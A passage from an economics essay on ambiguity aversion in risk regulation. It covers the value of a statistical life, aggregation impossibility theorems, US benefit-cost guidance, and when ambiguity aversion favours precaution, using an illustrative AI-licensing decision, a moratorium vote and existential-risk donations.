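The effect of ambiguity aversion can also be small compared with that of disagreement about the risk itself. Mary Riddel and Douglass Shaw surveyed 343 residents of southern Nevada about the transport of nuclear waste to a proposed store at Yucca Mountain. Riddel's university, UNLV, reports that residents put the health risk thousands of times higher than engineers did. *A theoretically-consistent empirical model of non-expected utility* (Riddel and Shaw 2006) presents a way to separate people's response to the risk from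 their response to ambiguity about it. *Uncertainty and measurement error in welfare models for risk changes* applies a related method and attributes roughly 12% of the external cost of nuclear-waste transport to the public's uncertainty about the risk. On that estimate, ambiguity adds about 14% to the cost that the perceived risk would have on its own, which is far less than the difference it would make to use the engineers' estimate of the risk instead of the residents'.

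### The value of a statistical life

Governments often value safety measures by the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Someone who pays $700 to lower the chance by one in 10,000 has a value of $7 million. The standard formula is

(u − v) / ((1 − p)u′ + pv′)

where p is the chance of death, u and v are the utilities of being alive and dead, and u′ and v′ are the utilities of an extra dollar in each case.

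*The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) shows that ambiguity aversion has a similar effect to an increase in p, the probability of death. If money is worth more to the living than the dead, this raises the value of a statistical life, because a person who thinks death is more likely expects to give up less by spending. The effect is usually small. For example, if money is worthless after death and ambiguity aversion makes someone behave as though p were 1% instead of 0.1%, the denominator (the expected marginal utility of money) falls from 0.999u′ to 0.99u′, which raises the value by only 0.9%.

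Treich concludes from a numerical example that ambiguity aversion cannot justify the large extra allowance for ambiguity that environmental policy apparently includes. In the working version, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), Treich likewise expects a modest effect on benefit-cost analysis. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey extend the analysis to choices where every option is ambiguous, as is usual in practice, and find that more ambiguity need not raise the value of a statistical life.

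These results concern small changes in the chance of death. A measure that lowers every estimate by the same small amount leaves the disagreement between them unchanged. Testing in the licensing example makes the disagreement matter much less, because it cuts the gap between expected utility at 0.1% and at 5% from about 49 to about 5. Ambiguity aversion could therefore matter more for the licence than for an ordinary safety regulation, provided people have similar attitudes to ambiguity when losses are this large.

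### From small bets to catastrophes

The largest bet in these experiments was €300, and subjects who lost it lost money the experimenters had just given them. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review found only limited and mixed evidence on whether laboratory measures predict what people do outside the laboratory.

People may also behave differently when facing shared dangers than when making private bets. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. A model with maxmin preferences predicts that people will contribute more when the chance of success and the effort it requires are ambiguous, but on average ambiguity had no effect on contributions.

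Even if the attitude does carry over, an analyst has to decide how it changes with the stakes. Cubitt and colleagues found a median θ of 0.079 for a prize of €16. Applying that figure directly to the licensing example is not a sensible way to set policy. If one unit of utility were worth €1, the median student would test the system, because the regulator switches from release to testing at a θ of about 0.02. If it were worth €1 million, the same attitude would mean a θ of 79,000, which is practically the maxmin rule.

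An exponential φ keeps aversion to a given euro amount of uncertainty constant, however large the stakes. But Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, found that this absolute aversion falls as stakes rise, while aversion in proportion to the stakes stays constant. A rough way to allow for this is to hold constant the product of θ and the gap between the best and worst outcomes. For the median student, the product is 0.079 × 16, or about 1.3. The gap in the licensing example is 1,010, so θ would be about 0.0013. Release would then be worth 6.91 and testing 5.68, so the regulator would release the system. Extending a pattern from small bets to catastrophes is speculative, but so is any other choice of scale.

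### The range of plausible parameters

Most of the average results for even chances and conflicting studies fall within a fairly narrow range when converted to the same units. The low end of the range below comes from the 48% that Kocher and colleagues found for an even chance of a gain, and the high end comes from the 7% premium that Cubitt and colleagues found for winning chances of 30% to 70%.

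| Rule | Plausible range for an average person | Licensing decision with these values |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin | α from about 0.5 to 0.6 | Test first |
| Ellsberg's rule | Weight on worst case from about 4% to 18% | Test first |
| Smooth model | θ times the gap in outcomes from about 0.2 to 2 | Release |

The rules disagree even though all three rows are based on the same choices. In the smooth model, the regulator switches to testing at a product of about 20, which is at least ten times what people show in these experiments. A θ of 0.02 is strong aversion for stakes of this size.

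The difference comes from how much weight each rule gives the 5% estimate. In the smooth model, modest aversion raises the estimate's influence only slightly above its second-order weight of 4.1%, whereas an alpha of 0.5 gives it half the weight, compared with a neutral 0.04. For the bets in these experiments, the neutral alpha is one half, and people's alphas exceed it by roughly 0.02 to 0.09. A regulator could instead add that excess to 0.04, giving an alpha between 0.06 and 0.13, a range that includes the switching point of 0.07.

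Measured attitudes therefore aren't enough to choose between release and testing, but they make very high values of alpha hard to defend as a description of ordinary people. A regulator who uses an alpha close to 1 over a wide range of priors is far more cautious than the average person in any of these studies, and needs a reason other than public attitudes. The analyst should also test complete neutrality, because many people are neutral and studies of unlikely losses conflict on whether people dislike or prefer ambiguity.

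## Deciding whose attitude a regulator should adopt

In experiments, the average person's alpha is roughly 0.5 to 0.6, but a regulator does not have to adopt that attitude. Officials could follow their own attitude, act as though they were neutral to ambiguity, or argue for an attitude that few people have. In the licensing example, with a best guess of 0.3% and a range from 0.1% to 5%, a neutral regulator releases the system and one with an alpha of 0.55 tests it.

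Citizens will live with the regulator's decisions, which is a reason for it to adopt their attitude to ambiguity. But many people in the experiments were neutral towards ambiguity and some preferred unknown odds, so a government that used the average attitude would act against the wishes of both groups. Some of the aversion also came from people who had trouble with compound lotteries, and few of them would want a regulator to repeat their mistake.

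An official's own attitude is harder to defend, because two companies with identical systems could get different decisions from different officials. Neutrality toward ambiguity avoids this, and benefit-cost analysis normally starts from it, but it disregards citizens who, after careful thought, would still pay to face known odds rather than unknown ones. An attitude justified by argument could be better than any of these if the argument is good enough.

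### Harsanyi's theorem

A government that wants to follow its citizens needs a way to combine their preferences. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that there is essentially only one way if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose that each citizen maximises expected utility and that the government does too. Suppose also that the government prefers one option to another whenever every citizen does, a requirement known as the Pareto principle. The government must then rank options by a weighted sum of the citizens' expected utilities:

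U(f) = w₁U₁(f) + … + wₙUₙ(f)

The theorem leaves the weights open, so someone still has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

The result no longer holds when citizens disagree about probabilities as well as about what they want. The economist Philippe Mongin and others showed that a government that maximises expected utility can then satisfy the Pareto principle only if it gives no weight to anyone whose probabilities differ from its own.

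### The impossibility theorem

Ambiguity aversion causes a similar problem even when citizens have identical beliefs, as Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2007). Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Each citizen has a complete, consistent and continuous ranking of the options, and so does the government.
- Some options, such as sure ones, cannot hedge anything, so mixing two options with one of them never changes their order. If two options built from these differ only when some event happens, changing what they share otherwise does not reverse their order.
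- For every citizen there is a pair of these options that matters to that citizen and to nobody else.
- The government prefers f to g whenever every citizen does.

Under these conditions, the government must again use a weighted sum, and it can give positive weight to two or more citizens only if all of them are neutral to ambiguity. A citizen who is not neutral either has no influence or is a dictator, whose preferences the government adopts.

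A small example shows the clash. A city has money for one clinic. Maya lives in the north and Leo in the south, and each gets a utility of 1 from a clinic in their own district and 0 otherwise. Both follow the maxmin rule. Under the survey plan, the city builds wherever a geological survey finds firmer ground, and both think the chance that the north has firmer ground is between 30% and 70%. Under the lottery plan, the probabilities are known: 45% for a clinic in the north, 45% for one in the south, and 10% for no clinic.

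| Plan | Value to Maya | Value to Leo | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.5** |
| Lottery | **0.45** | **0.45** | 0.45 |

If the city weights Maya and Leo equally, a clinic in either district is worth 0.5. The survey plan always produces a clinic, so it is worth 0.5 whatever the survey finds, and the city prefers it to the lottery, even though Maya and Leo both prefer the lottery. Changing the weights removes this conflict only if one of them gets a weight of zero. Otherwise, the city would still be indifferent between a clinic in one district and some known chance of a clinic in the other, and the same conflict would arise with those two outcomes.

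Gajdos and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the smooth model has the same problem, even if both people are equally averse to ambiguity. Later papers have extended the impossibility result to nearly all the standard rules, including the variational and multiplier rules.

The city could respect the unanimous preference by averaging Maya's and Leo's valuations, which gives 0.3 for the survey and 0.45 for the lottery. But it would then value the survey plan at 0.3 while knowing that the result will be worth 0.5. It could instead use the lower of the two valuations. A northern or southern clinic is then worth 0, because one of the residents gets nothing from it, yet the survey plan, which leads to one of these clinics, is worth 0.3. Someone who cares about giving both residents a chance might accept this, but it is an odd way to compare plans that differ only in what the city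 knows.

The problem also disappears if everyone has the same tastes. Experts advising one regulator have the same tastes when they adopt the regulator's utilities, but citizens affected by AI do not. Nearly all citizens would lose from a catastrophe, while some would benefit much more than others from a safe system.

### Spurious unanimity

It's not clear that the city in this example does anything wrong. Maya prefers the lottery because she fears the firmer ground is in the south, while Leo fears it is in the north. Whatever the true probability, their chances of getting a clinic add up to 100% under the survey plan and 90% under the lottery, so at least one of them is mistaken about which plan serves them better.

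Mongin called agreement of this general kind spurious unanimity. In the standard case, people have different beliefs and different values, and the two differences cancel out. The example below is a vote on a moratorium on training more powerful AI models. The gains are invented and measured relative to having no moratorium.

| Voters | Gain if the models would be very powerful | Gain if progress would stall | Their probability of very powerful models | Expected gain |
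|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 10 | −20 | 80% | 4 |
| Investors | −20 | 10 | 20% | 4 |

The workers vote for the moratorium because they expect powerful models and want to keep their jobs. If progress stalled, the moratorium would only deprive them of some useful tools. The investors vote for it because they expect progress to stall and want to avoid paying for data centres that never make a profit. If the models were powerful, the moratorium would cost the investors a fortune. But whatever happens, one group gains 10 and the other loses 20. The workers benefit on average only if the chance of powerful models is above two thirds, and the investors only if it is below one third, so no single probability could justify both votes.

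A regulator should therefore be wary of citing such a vote as a mandate. The vote would be a stronger mandate if all the voters wanted to avoid the same disaster and disagreed only about how likely it was.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to options whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. If citizens maximise expected utility, a government can then average their beliefs and, separately, their utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worried that a ruling party might otherwise use the impossibility results as an excuse to ignore minorities. Their solution does not work for Maya and Leo, who already have the same set of priors. Gajdos and colleagues conclude that a ruling party could use the excuse again when citizens are ambiguity averse.

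### Counting only robust preferences

A better solution is to apply the Pareto principle only to firm preferences, which Danan, Gajdos and colleagues' *Robust Social Decisions* (2016) calls unambiguous. A person unambiguously prefers one policy to another if the first policy's expected utility is at least as high under every prior the person finds plausible. Maya does not unambiguously prefer the lottery, because the survey would give her a 70% chance of a clinic under her most favourable prior. Leo doesn't either, so the city is free to choose the survey plan.

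With this restriction, the government can take a weighted sum of its citizens' utilities, as in Harsanyi's work, if it uses only priors that every citizen with a positive weight finds plausible. Danan and colleagues give European climate policy as an example. If the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming at 10% to 50% and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%, the European Commission should use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

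If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission could satisfy the principle only by ignoring one government. Danan and colleagues suggest a weaker principle, which covers only choices where everyone has the same tastes over the outcomes. It allows any weighted average of priors, provided at least one citizen finds each prior plausible. With the original French range, the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%.

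Suppose that in the licensing example developers put the probability of danger at 0.1% to 2%, while residents near the data centre put it at 1% to 10%. Testing has the highest expected utility throughout the overlap, 1% to 2%, so the regulator can choose it without adopting any particular attitude to ambiguity. Under the weaker principle, the regulator could use the whole range from 0.1% to 10%. An alpha between 0.03 and 0.56 then leads to testing, and a higher one leads to prohibition. Because 0.56 lies within the range of average alphas measured in experiments, the experiments would not determine which of the two to choose.

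Using the overlap gives the most confident person the most influence, which is a serious drawback. Anyone in this dispute who was certain that the probability was 1.5% would force the regulator to use exactly that figure, unless the regulator gave them no weight. An overlap is also unlikely in a large population. AI researchers' answers to one question about extinction ranged from 0% to 100%, and under the weaker principle a range that wide rules out nothing.

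More important for choosing an attitude, Danan and colleagues find that citizens' utilities and sets of priors constrain the government, but their aversion to ambiguity, however strong, does not. The government then chooses how much weight to put on an option's lowest expected utility. Virtually any consistent ranking that respects the government's unambiguous preferences amounts to some such choice, including expected utility with a single prior from the set. A regulator who departs from the measured average attitude therefore isn't overriding anything that the principle protects.

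### Caution without cautious citizens

A government might have reasons to be averse to ambiguity even if no citizen is. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, every citizen maximises expected utility with one prior. Because the citizens disagree, the government has a set of priors, and it applies the maxmin rule to that set. The model assumes this rule, so it shows that a government can be averse to ambiguity when its citizens are not, but it does not show that the government should be.

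In *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, Li (2022) considers a planner who worries about relying on imprecise beliefs and accepts a version of the Pareto principle that does not depend on them. This principle implies that the planner must be averse to ambiguity. Anyone who accepts it has a reason for caution that does not depend on laboratory results, though Li's result does not determine how large a regulator's alpha should be.

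Other economists do without an attitude to ambiguity. Under a criterion that Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014, a government prefers one policy to another only if the first does better under every weighted average of the citizens' beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains that they had in mind citizens whose beliefs are distorted by psychological biases. With equal weights on the two groups, this criterion rejects the moratorium, because the total gain is −10 whatever happens. But like the objective ranking of Gilboa and colleagues, it leaves many other pairs of policies unranked, including release and testing in the licensing example.

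### Pooling and its limits

The main argument for ambiguity neutrality is that a government makes many decisions and spreads their costs over many people. Suppose an agency licenses 1,000 products and knows only that each has a 1% to 3% chance of failing. If the errors in its estimates are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out, and about 20 products will fail. An agency that applied the maxmin rule to each product separately would prepare for 30 failures and waste money almost every time.

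This works only if the errors are unrelated. If the agency relied on the same flawed test for all 1,000 products, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from 10 to 30. Adding more products would make the failure rate steadier, but the agency still would not know what the rate was.

Spreading one loss over many people also makes ambiguity matter less, at least under some rules. If the chance of a €1 million loss is either 1% or 5%, with equal second-order weights, a neutral person would pay €30,000 to avoid it. The table gives the extra amount that people averse to ambiguity would pay in total. The figures for the smooth model use the median student's θ of 0.079 per euro.

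| Rule | One person bears the loss | A million people share it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | €19,991 | €16 |
| Maxmin | €20,000 | €20,000 |

Under the smooth model, each person's share is so small that they are practically neutral toward ambiguity. Under the maxmin rule, each person would pay two cents extra, and the total is the same as before. A defender of neutrality must therefore assume that ambiguity aversion fades as stakes shrink, which is plausible, but not every rule allows it.

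Neither kind of pooling applies to a catastrophe that affects everyone. People cannot share out the loss from extinction, because each of them bears it in full. If each of the million people stood to lose €1 million, every one of them would pay almost €20,000 extra under either rule. A government also cannot count on later successes to make up for the failure, since there may be no later decisions. The pooling argument for neutrality therefore fails here, but that alone does not show that the government should be averse.

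Many disasters fall between these cases, because nobody knows how likely the separate losses are to occur together. In the earthquake example of Blanchet and colleagues, suppose the local hospital can cope with one collapse but not two. If the planner fully protects two of the three buildings, the hospital will always cope. If each building has a two-thirds chance of surviving, the hospital has about a 26% chance of being overwhelmed when the collapses are independent. If the planner does not know how the collapses are related, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

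A planner who dislikes ambiguity about the total will therefore tend to protect some people fully and leave others exposed. Blanchet and colleagues prove that this conflict with equality arises for any measure of total loss that counts everyone alike, not just the number of collapses. Their result assumes that protection does not have diminishing returns, as is true of vaccines that work much better once most people have them. Where the first units of protection help the most, equality may be easier to reconcile with caution. A regulator that adopts an attitude to ambiguity may also be deciding who gets protected, and citizens could reasonably object to that even if they share the attitude.

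### Official practice in the United States

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on benefit-cost analysis. The office published a revised version in November 2023, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) reinstated the September 2003 version. The revision had lowered the discount rate for future benefits, which would have made spending on distant dangers easier to justify. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) explains that it had also covered the distribution of costs and benefits and the global effects of climate change.

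The 2003 version has no separate treatment of catastrophic risk. Agencies should estimate costs and benefits in money where they can and describe the rest. When an important benefit has no reliable figure, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how large it would have to be to justify the rule. In the licensing example, testing instead of releasing breaks even at the threshold of 0.44%, so an official has to judge whether the probability of danger is higher than that. If serious estimates fall on both sides, break-even analysis doesn't show which to favour, and the official's own attitude is likely to decide the case without anyone noticing.

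The guidance may also matter less than it used to. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that the administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules that no statute requires, regardless of their benefits and costs.

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposes adding catastrophic and existential risks to the circular, recommends benefit-cost analysis for them, and rejects the precautionary principle. Phillips-Robins argues that officials cannot avoid probabilities, since every choice implies some. Someone who takes the New York subway, for example, must think the chance of a terrorist attack that day is negligible. But a choice implies only a rough range of probabilities. A regulator who tests the system in the licensing example acts as though the probability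 of danger were between 0.44% and 5.66%, and the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem do not fit any single probability.

Phillips-Robins also objects that the principle is too strict in some cases and gives no guidance in others, both familiar faults of maximin. For example, maximin would reject a drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a hidden fault that would harm millions. If five million people took the drug, a 0.001% chance of harming all of them would amount to 50 expected injuries, so a regulator using maxmin expected utility would approve it unless the set of priors included a far higher chance of the fault.

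A supporter of precaution might apply the principle only to dangers above some minimum probability. Phillips-Robins replies that choosing the minimum already requires numbers, so the agency might as well use them in a benefit-cost analysis. This is fair, but decision rules based on sets of priors also use numbers. The remaining disagreement is whether the high estimates deserve extra weight.

Phillips-Robins does not completely trust the numbers either, reasoning that an extraordinary claimed benefit is often a sign of a mistake in the estimate. If a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss determines the answer, the agency should also explain in words why the policy is sensible. Such an explanation would be just as useful to a maxmin regulator, whose decision may depend on one doubtful prior.

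### What the regulator should disclose

The essay's proposals rest partly on the idea from administrative law that officials decide better and are more accountable when they have to give reasons. Giving reasons is especially important when a regulator chooses an attitude to ambiguity, because no later evidence will show whether the choice was right.

The regulator should publish the neutral answer next to its own. In the licensing example, at the best guess of 0.3%, testing yields 1.29 fewer units of expected utility than release. Publishing this difference lets people object if they think the regulator's caution sacrifices too much. The regulator should also report the point at which the decision would change, such as a weight of 3% on the worst case under Ellsberg's rule, so that readers who would have chosen a different attitude can check whether it would change the decision.

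The regulator should report facts and values separately, and name who supplied the range of probabilities and who chose how much weight the worst one gets. If it appeals to public support, it should report what supporters expect to gain and how likely they think it is, so that nobody mistakes a vote like the one on the moratorium for agreement. If it relies on an experiment, it should report the size of the bets and the range of chances that the researchers assumed.

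A regulator should apply its arguments consistently. If the reason for extra caution about an AI system is that everyone would suffer the loss at once, the same reason supports extra caution about research on dangerous pathogens, but not about a medical device whose failures are local and unrelated.

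## Checking whether ambiguity aversion favours the precautionary option

In the licensing example, more ambiguity aversion has so far always led to more caution, but this result depends on the example. Some precautions make expected utility vary more across priors, which an ambiguity-averse person dislikes. Before citing ambiguity aversion as a reason for a precaution, an analyst should check that it favours that precaution.

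### Adjusted weights

Millner and colleagues derive a condition for the smooth ambiguity model. Suppose a policymaker chooses a level of precaution a, such as how far to cut emissions. Each prior m has a second-order weight μₘ and gives a an expected utility EUₘ(a). The value of a is

V(a) = Σ μₘ × φ(EUₘ(a))

Let sₘ be what a little more precaution adds to expected utility under prior m, after subtracting its cost. At the best level of precaution, a little more adds nothing to V, so

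Σ μₘ × φ′(EUₘ) × sₘ = 0

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Dividing each term by the same total turns the factors in front of sₘ into weights that add up to one:

adjusted weight on m = μₘ × φ′(EUₘ) / Σ μₙ × φ′(EUₙ)

Someone neutral to ambiguity would use the unadjusted weights μₘ. An ambiguity-averse person has a concave φ, which is steeper where expected utility is lower, so the adjusted weights shift towards the priors that give lower expected utility. Greater aversion makes this shift larger.

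At the level of precaution that a neutral person would choose, the plain weighted average of the sₘ is zero, so more precaution would help under some priors and hurt under others. An ambiguity-averse person takes more precaution than the neutral person if it helps under the priors with low expected utility, which makes the adjusted average positive, and less if it helps under the priors with high expected utility, which makes the adjusted average negative.

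Ambiguity aversion raises precaution if EUₘ and sₘ are anti-comonotonic (one falls whenever the other rises across the priors) and lowers it if they are comonotonic (they rise together). The result also requires each EUₘ to have diminishing returns to precaution.

For example, a city has one model that predicts mild floods and another that predicts severe ones, and gives each a weight of one half. With no precautions, expected utility is 10 under the mild model and 0 under the severe one. The city is considering a storm barrier, which helps only in severe floods, and street pumps, which help in mild floods but fail completely in severe ones. Spending an amount a on either measure reduces utility by a². The table shows results for each measure separately, with φ(x) = −exp(−θx) and θ = 0.1.

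| | Storm barrier | Street pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, mild model | 10 − a² | 10 + 4a − a² |
| Expected utility, severe model | 4a − a² | −a² |
| Best a for a neutral city | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted weight on severe model at a = 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Best a for an ambiguity-averse city | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| Best a under maxmin expected utility | 2 | 0 |

A neutral city spends the same on either measure, because the average benefit is the same. An ambiguity-averse city spends more on the barrier and less on the pumps. At a = 1, the pumps have widened the gap between the two models from 10 to 14, while the barrier has narrowed it to 6. Ambiguity aversion reduces spending on a measure that works only in the mild scenarios, because the measure helps where the city is already doing well, while the city still pays for it in the scenarios it now gives the most weight.

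The adjusted weights depend on the policy. As the city spends more on the barrier, the gap narrows and the weight on the severe model falls, from 0.65 to 0.62 at the new optimum. An analyst therefore can't apply weights calculated under the current policy to every alternative.

One example from Millner and colleagues has the same form as the barrier. Under one model, the climate does not respond to emissions, so cutting them is a pure cost. Under the other, cutting emissions makes severe damage less likely. Cuts help only under the worse model, so ambiguity aversion favours them. But ambiguity aversion can count against cuts if they bring the least benefit when people are poorest, and Millner and colleagues regard which case holds in practice as an empirical question. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, similarly find that aversion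 to ambiguity about where a climate threshold lies can strengthen or weaken the threshold's effect on the best policy.

### Insurance and prevention

Economists distinguish self-insurance, which reduces the size of a possible loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) show that ambiguity aversion can raise the demand for self-insurance and lower the demand for self-protection against the same loss.

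They use essentially the same condition as Millner and colleagues, but require it only at the level of precaution an ambiguity-neutral person would choose. They also show that the condition is necessary in the sense that, if it fails for some pair of priors, some second-order weights on those two priors make ambiguity aversion have the opposite effect.

Suppose a household has $100,000 and might lose $64,000. Its utility is the square root of its wealth in thousands of dollars, so its utility is 10 without the loss and 6 with it. The chance of the loss is either 10% or 50%, and the household gives the two equal weight. If ambiguity aversion raises the weight on 50% from one half to two thirds, the household acts as though the chance of the loss were about 37% instead of 30%.

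| What the household would pay for a small amount of | Neutral | Ambiguity averse |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, per dollar received after a loss | 42 cents | 49 cents |
| Prevention, per percentage point off the chance of loss | $667 | $643 |

Insurance is worth more to the ambiguity-averse household because it is more likely to pay out under the worse prior. Prevention that takes one percentage point off the chance of loss has the same benefit under both priors, 1% of the four units of utility at stake. But the household pays for prevention whether or not the loss occurs, and a dollar matters more after a loss. Paying therefore reduces expected utility more under the worse prior, which makes prevention slightly less attractive to the averse household. In Treich's result on the value of a statistical life, ambiguity aversion makes prevention more attractive, because money is usually worth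 less to people if they die than if they survive.

The effect on prevention is small here, and it can reverse for a different kind of prevention. Arthur Snow studied effort that reduces every possible probability of loss by the same proportion. Cutting the chance of loss by a tenth removes five percentage points under the 50% prior but only one under the 10% prior, so the benefit is greatest under the worse prior, which an ambiguity-averse person weights most heavily. In Snow's model, ambiguity aversion always increases this kind of prevention. Alary and colleagues find that the case for effort weakens further if it instead achieves less under the worse prior.

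The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people take precautions. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers people who make the effort before the uncertainty resolves, and derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises both kinds of precaution. Because these people pay in advance, the payment does not come out of what they have left after a loss. Alary and colleagues' result on insurance assumes that the ambiguity concerns the chance of only one state, and it need not hold if the chances of other losses are ambiguous in other ways.

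Testing in the licensing example works like insurance, because it reduces the harm from a dangerous system from 1000 to 100. Suppose the regulator could also fund research that makes the system less likely to be dangerous. If the research lowered the probability of danger by 0.1 percentage points under every prior, it would add 1.01 to the expected utility of release under each one, and ambiguity aversion would not affect its value. If it halved the probability, it would add about 0.5 when the initial probability was 0.1% and about 25 when it was 5%, so an ambiguity-averse regulator would value it much more than a neutral one. The regulator therefore needs to know how well the research would work if the probability of danger is high.

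### When precaution has its own unknown risk

People may also be unsure whether a precaution will work. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* studies consumers who don't know how likely their insurer is to pay a valid claim. Buying cover reduces one source of ambiguity for them but adds ambiguity about whether claims will be paid, and the paper finds that ambiguity aversion lowers their demand for insurance.

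A precaution can also create a danger. In the licensing example, suppose that if the regulator tests or prohibits the system, a less careful rival may release one first and cause a loss of 1000 on top of whatever else happens. The chance of this, r, could be anywhere from 0 to 6%. Immediate release removes it. The expected utilities are then

Release: 10 − 1010p

Test first: 6 − 106p − 1000r

Prohibit: −1000r

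As before, p is the probability that the regulator's own system is dangerous and runs from 0.1% to 5%. If the set allows every combination of p and r, all three options do worst when both are highest.

| Highest possible r | Release | Test first | Prohibit | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −40.5 | **0.7** | 0 | Test first |
| 3% | −40.5 | **−29.3** | −30 | Test first |
| 6% | **−40.5** | −59.3 | −60 | Release |

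Release becomes the maxmin choice once r can exceed 4.12%. If r can reach 6%, release has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum (8.99 against 5.89), so even the less extreme alpha-maxmin rule selects it for every α. If r can reach only 3%, the regulator tests when α is above 0.22, compared with 0.07 without a rival, so the second source of ambiguity weakens the case for caution.

Ambiguity aversion can also make the regulator less cautious. Suppose the regulator's best guesses are 1% for p and 0.1% for r. Release then has an expected utility of −0.1, testing 3.94 and prohibition −1, so an ambiguity-neutral regulator tests. A maxmin regulator, using the full ranges for p and r, releases the system.

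This result assumes that immediate release completely removes the danger from the rival, and that p and r can vary independently. If more than about 31% of that danger remained after release, the maxmin regulator would choose testing instead. The result also changes if the rival's system is dangerous exactly when the regulator's own system is. If the rival releases first with probability k, the extra loss then has a probability of k × p. When p is 5%, testing is worth 0.7 − 50k, so release is better only if k could be above about 82%. The regulator should therefore check whether the two dangers have a common cause before combining the worst figure for each.

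An analyst can easily prejudge the answer by giving one danger a range and the other a single number. Ambiguity aversion favours testing if p has a range and r is set to zero, but it favours release if r has a range and p is fixed at 0.3%. Neither result is informative unless the analyst applied the same standard of evidence to both dangers.

### Giving to reduce existential risk

Donors face a similar choice between a near-term project with reliable benefits and an effort to prevent an existential catastrophe. Suppose the project is worth 1 whatever happens later, and humanity's survival is worth 100. A simple model of the choice distinguishes three states:

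| | Catastrophe either way | The effort is decisive | Survival either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term project | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Existential risk reduction | 0 | 100 | 100 |

First suppose the donor is sure that risk reduction would be enough to prevent a catastrophe but doesn't know whether it is needed. Risk reduction then guarantees 100, while the near-term project might yield only 1, so a maxmin donor chooses risk reduction. Now suppose the donor is sure that risk reduction is needed but doesn't know whether it would be enough. The near-term project then guarantees 1, while risk reduction might yield nothing, so a maxmin donor chooses the project.

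The second case does not show that ambiguity aversion generally works against existential risk reduction, although it may seem easier to know that a safeguard is needed than that it will succeed. In this model, being sure that the effort is needed means being sure that a catastrophe will happen without it. Few people believe that, and the median estimates in most surveys are far below 100%. The second case also requires extreme aversion. If the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 100%, risk reduction is worth 100 × (1 − α) under the alpha-maxmin rule, so the donor chooses the near-term project only if α is above 0.99. With an α of 0.6, risk reduction is worth 40.

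In a more realistic version, the effort has a small chance of being decisive. If that chance is 1%, the two options have the same expected utility. The table keeps the average chance at 1% and varies what the donor does not know.

| What the donor does not know | Near-term project | Risk reduction | Ambiguity aversion favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the effort is needed (decisive 0% to 2%, catastrophe either way 10%) | 89 to 91 | 90 | Risk reduction |
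| Whether the effort would work (decisive 0% to 2%, survival either way 90%) | 91 | 90 to 92 | Near-term project |
| Whether humanity is doomed or safe regardless (decisive 1%, catastrophe either way 0% to 20%) | 80 to 100 | 80 to 100 | Neither |

Ambiguity about the size of the threat therefore doesn't determine which option a donor should favour. In the last row, this ambiguity is very large but doesn't change the choice, because it affects both options equally.

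The model also assumes that the donor cares about how well the world goes overall. Some donors care instead about the difference they make. For them, the near-term project is worth 1 in every state, and risk reduction is worth 100 if it is decisive and 0 otherwise. In the first row, the expected value of risk reduction would range from 0 to 2 while the project's stayed at 1, so ambiguity aversion would favour the project.

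Buchak compares a reliable health programme with what she calls existential insurance, a donation that slightly lowers the chance of a massively bad event. In her example, the event has a utility of −100, and both options add 1 to expected utility on average. She finds that ambiguity about how much the donation lowers that chance counts against it. Suppose the chance of the event is 3% and the donation lowers it by between 0.33 and 1.67 percentage points. With an α of 0.6, the donation adds about 0.87, compared with 1 for the health programme.

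Buchak allows an exception for donations that hedge ambiguity already in the world. Suppose the chance of the event is unknown, between 1% and 5%, and the donation lowers it by a third. The reduction again ranges from 0.33 to 1.67 percentage points, but now the largest reduction comes when the event is most likely. With the same α, the donation adds about 1.13 and beats the health programme.

Risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, always favours existential insurance in Buchak's comparison. It can therefore conflict with ambiguity aversion, which favours the health programme if the donor doubts whether the donation works. For a donor with both attitudes, the choice then depends on which is stronger.

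### Finding the direction before a full calculation

An analyst can often find the direction of the effect without choosing φ, θ or α:

1. List what is unknown about each option, including the cautious ones. Ask whether the precaution might fail, and whether it might cause a loss of its own.
2. Identify the priors under which the policy that a neutral person would choose does worst.
3. Estimate what a little more precaution would add under those priors, after its cost, and compare this with what it would add under the favourable ones. Ambiguity aversion favours the precaution if it adds more under the unfavourable priors and counts against it if it adds less. If it adds the same under all of them, aversion has no effect.
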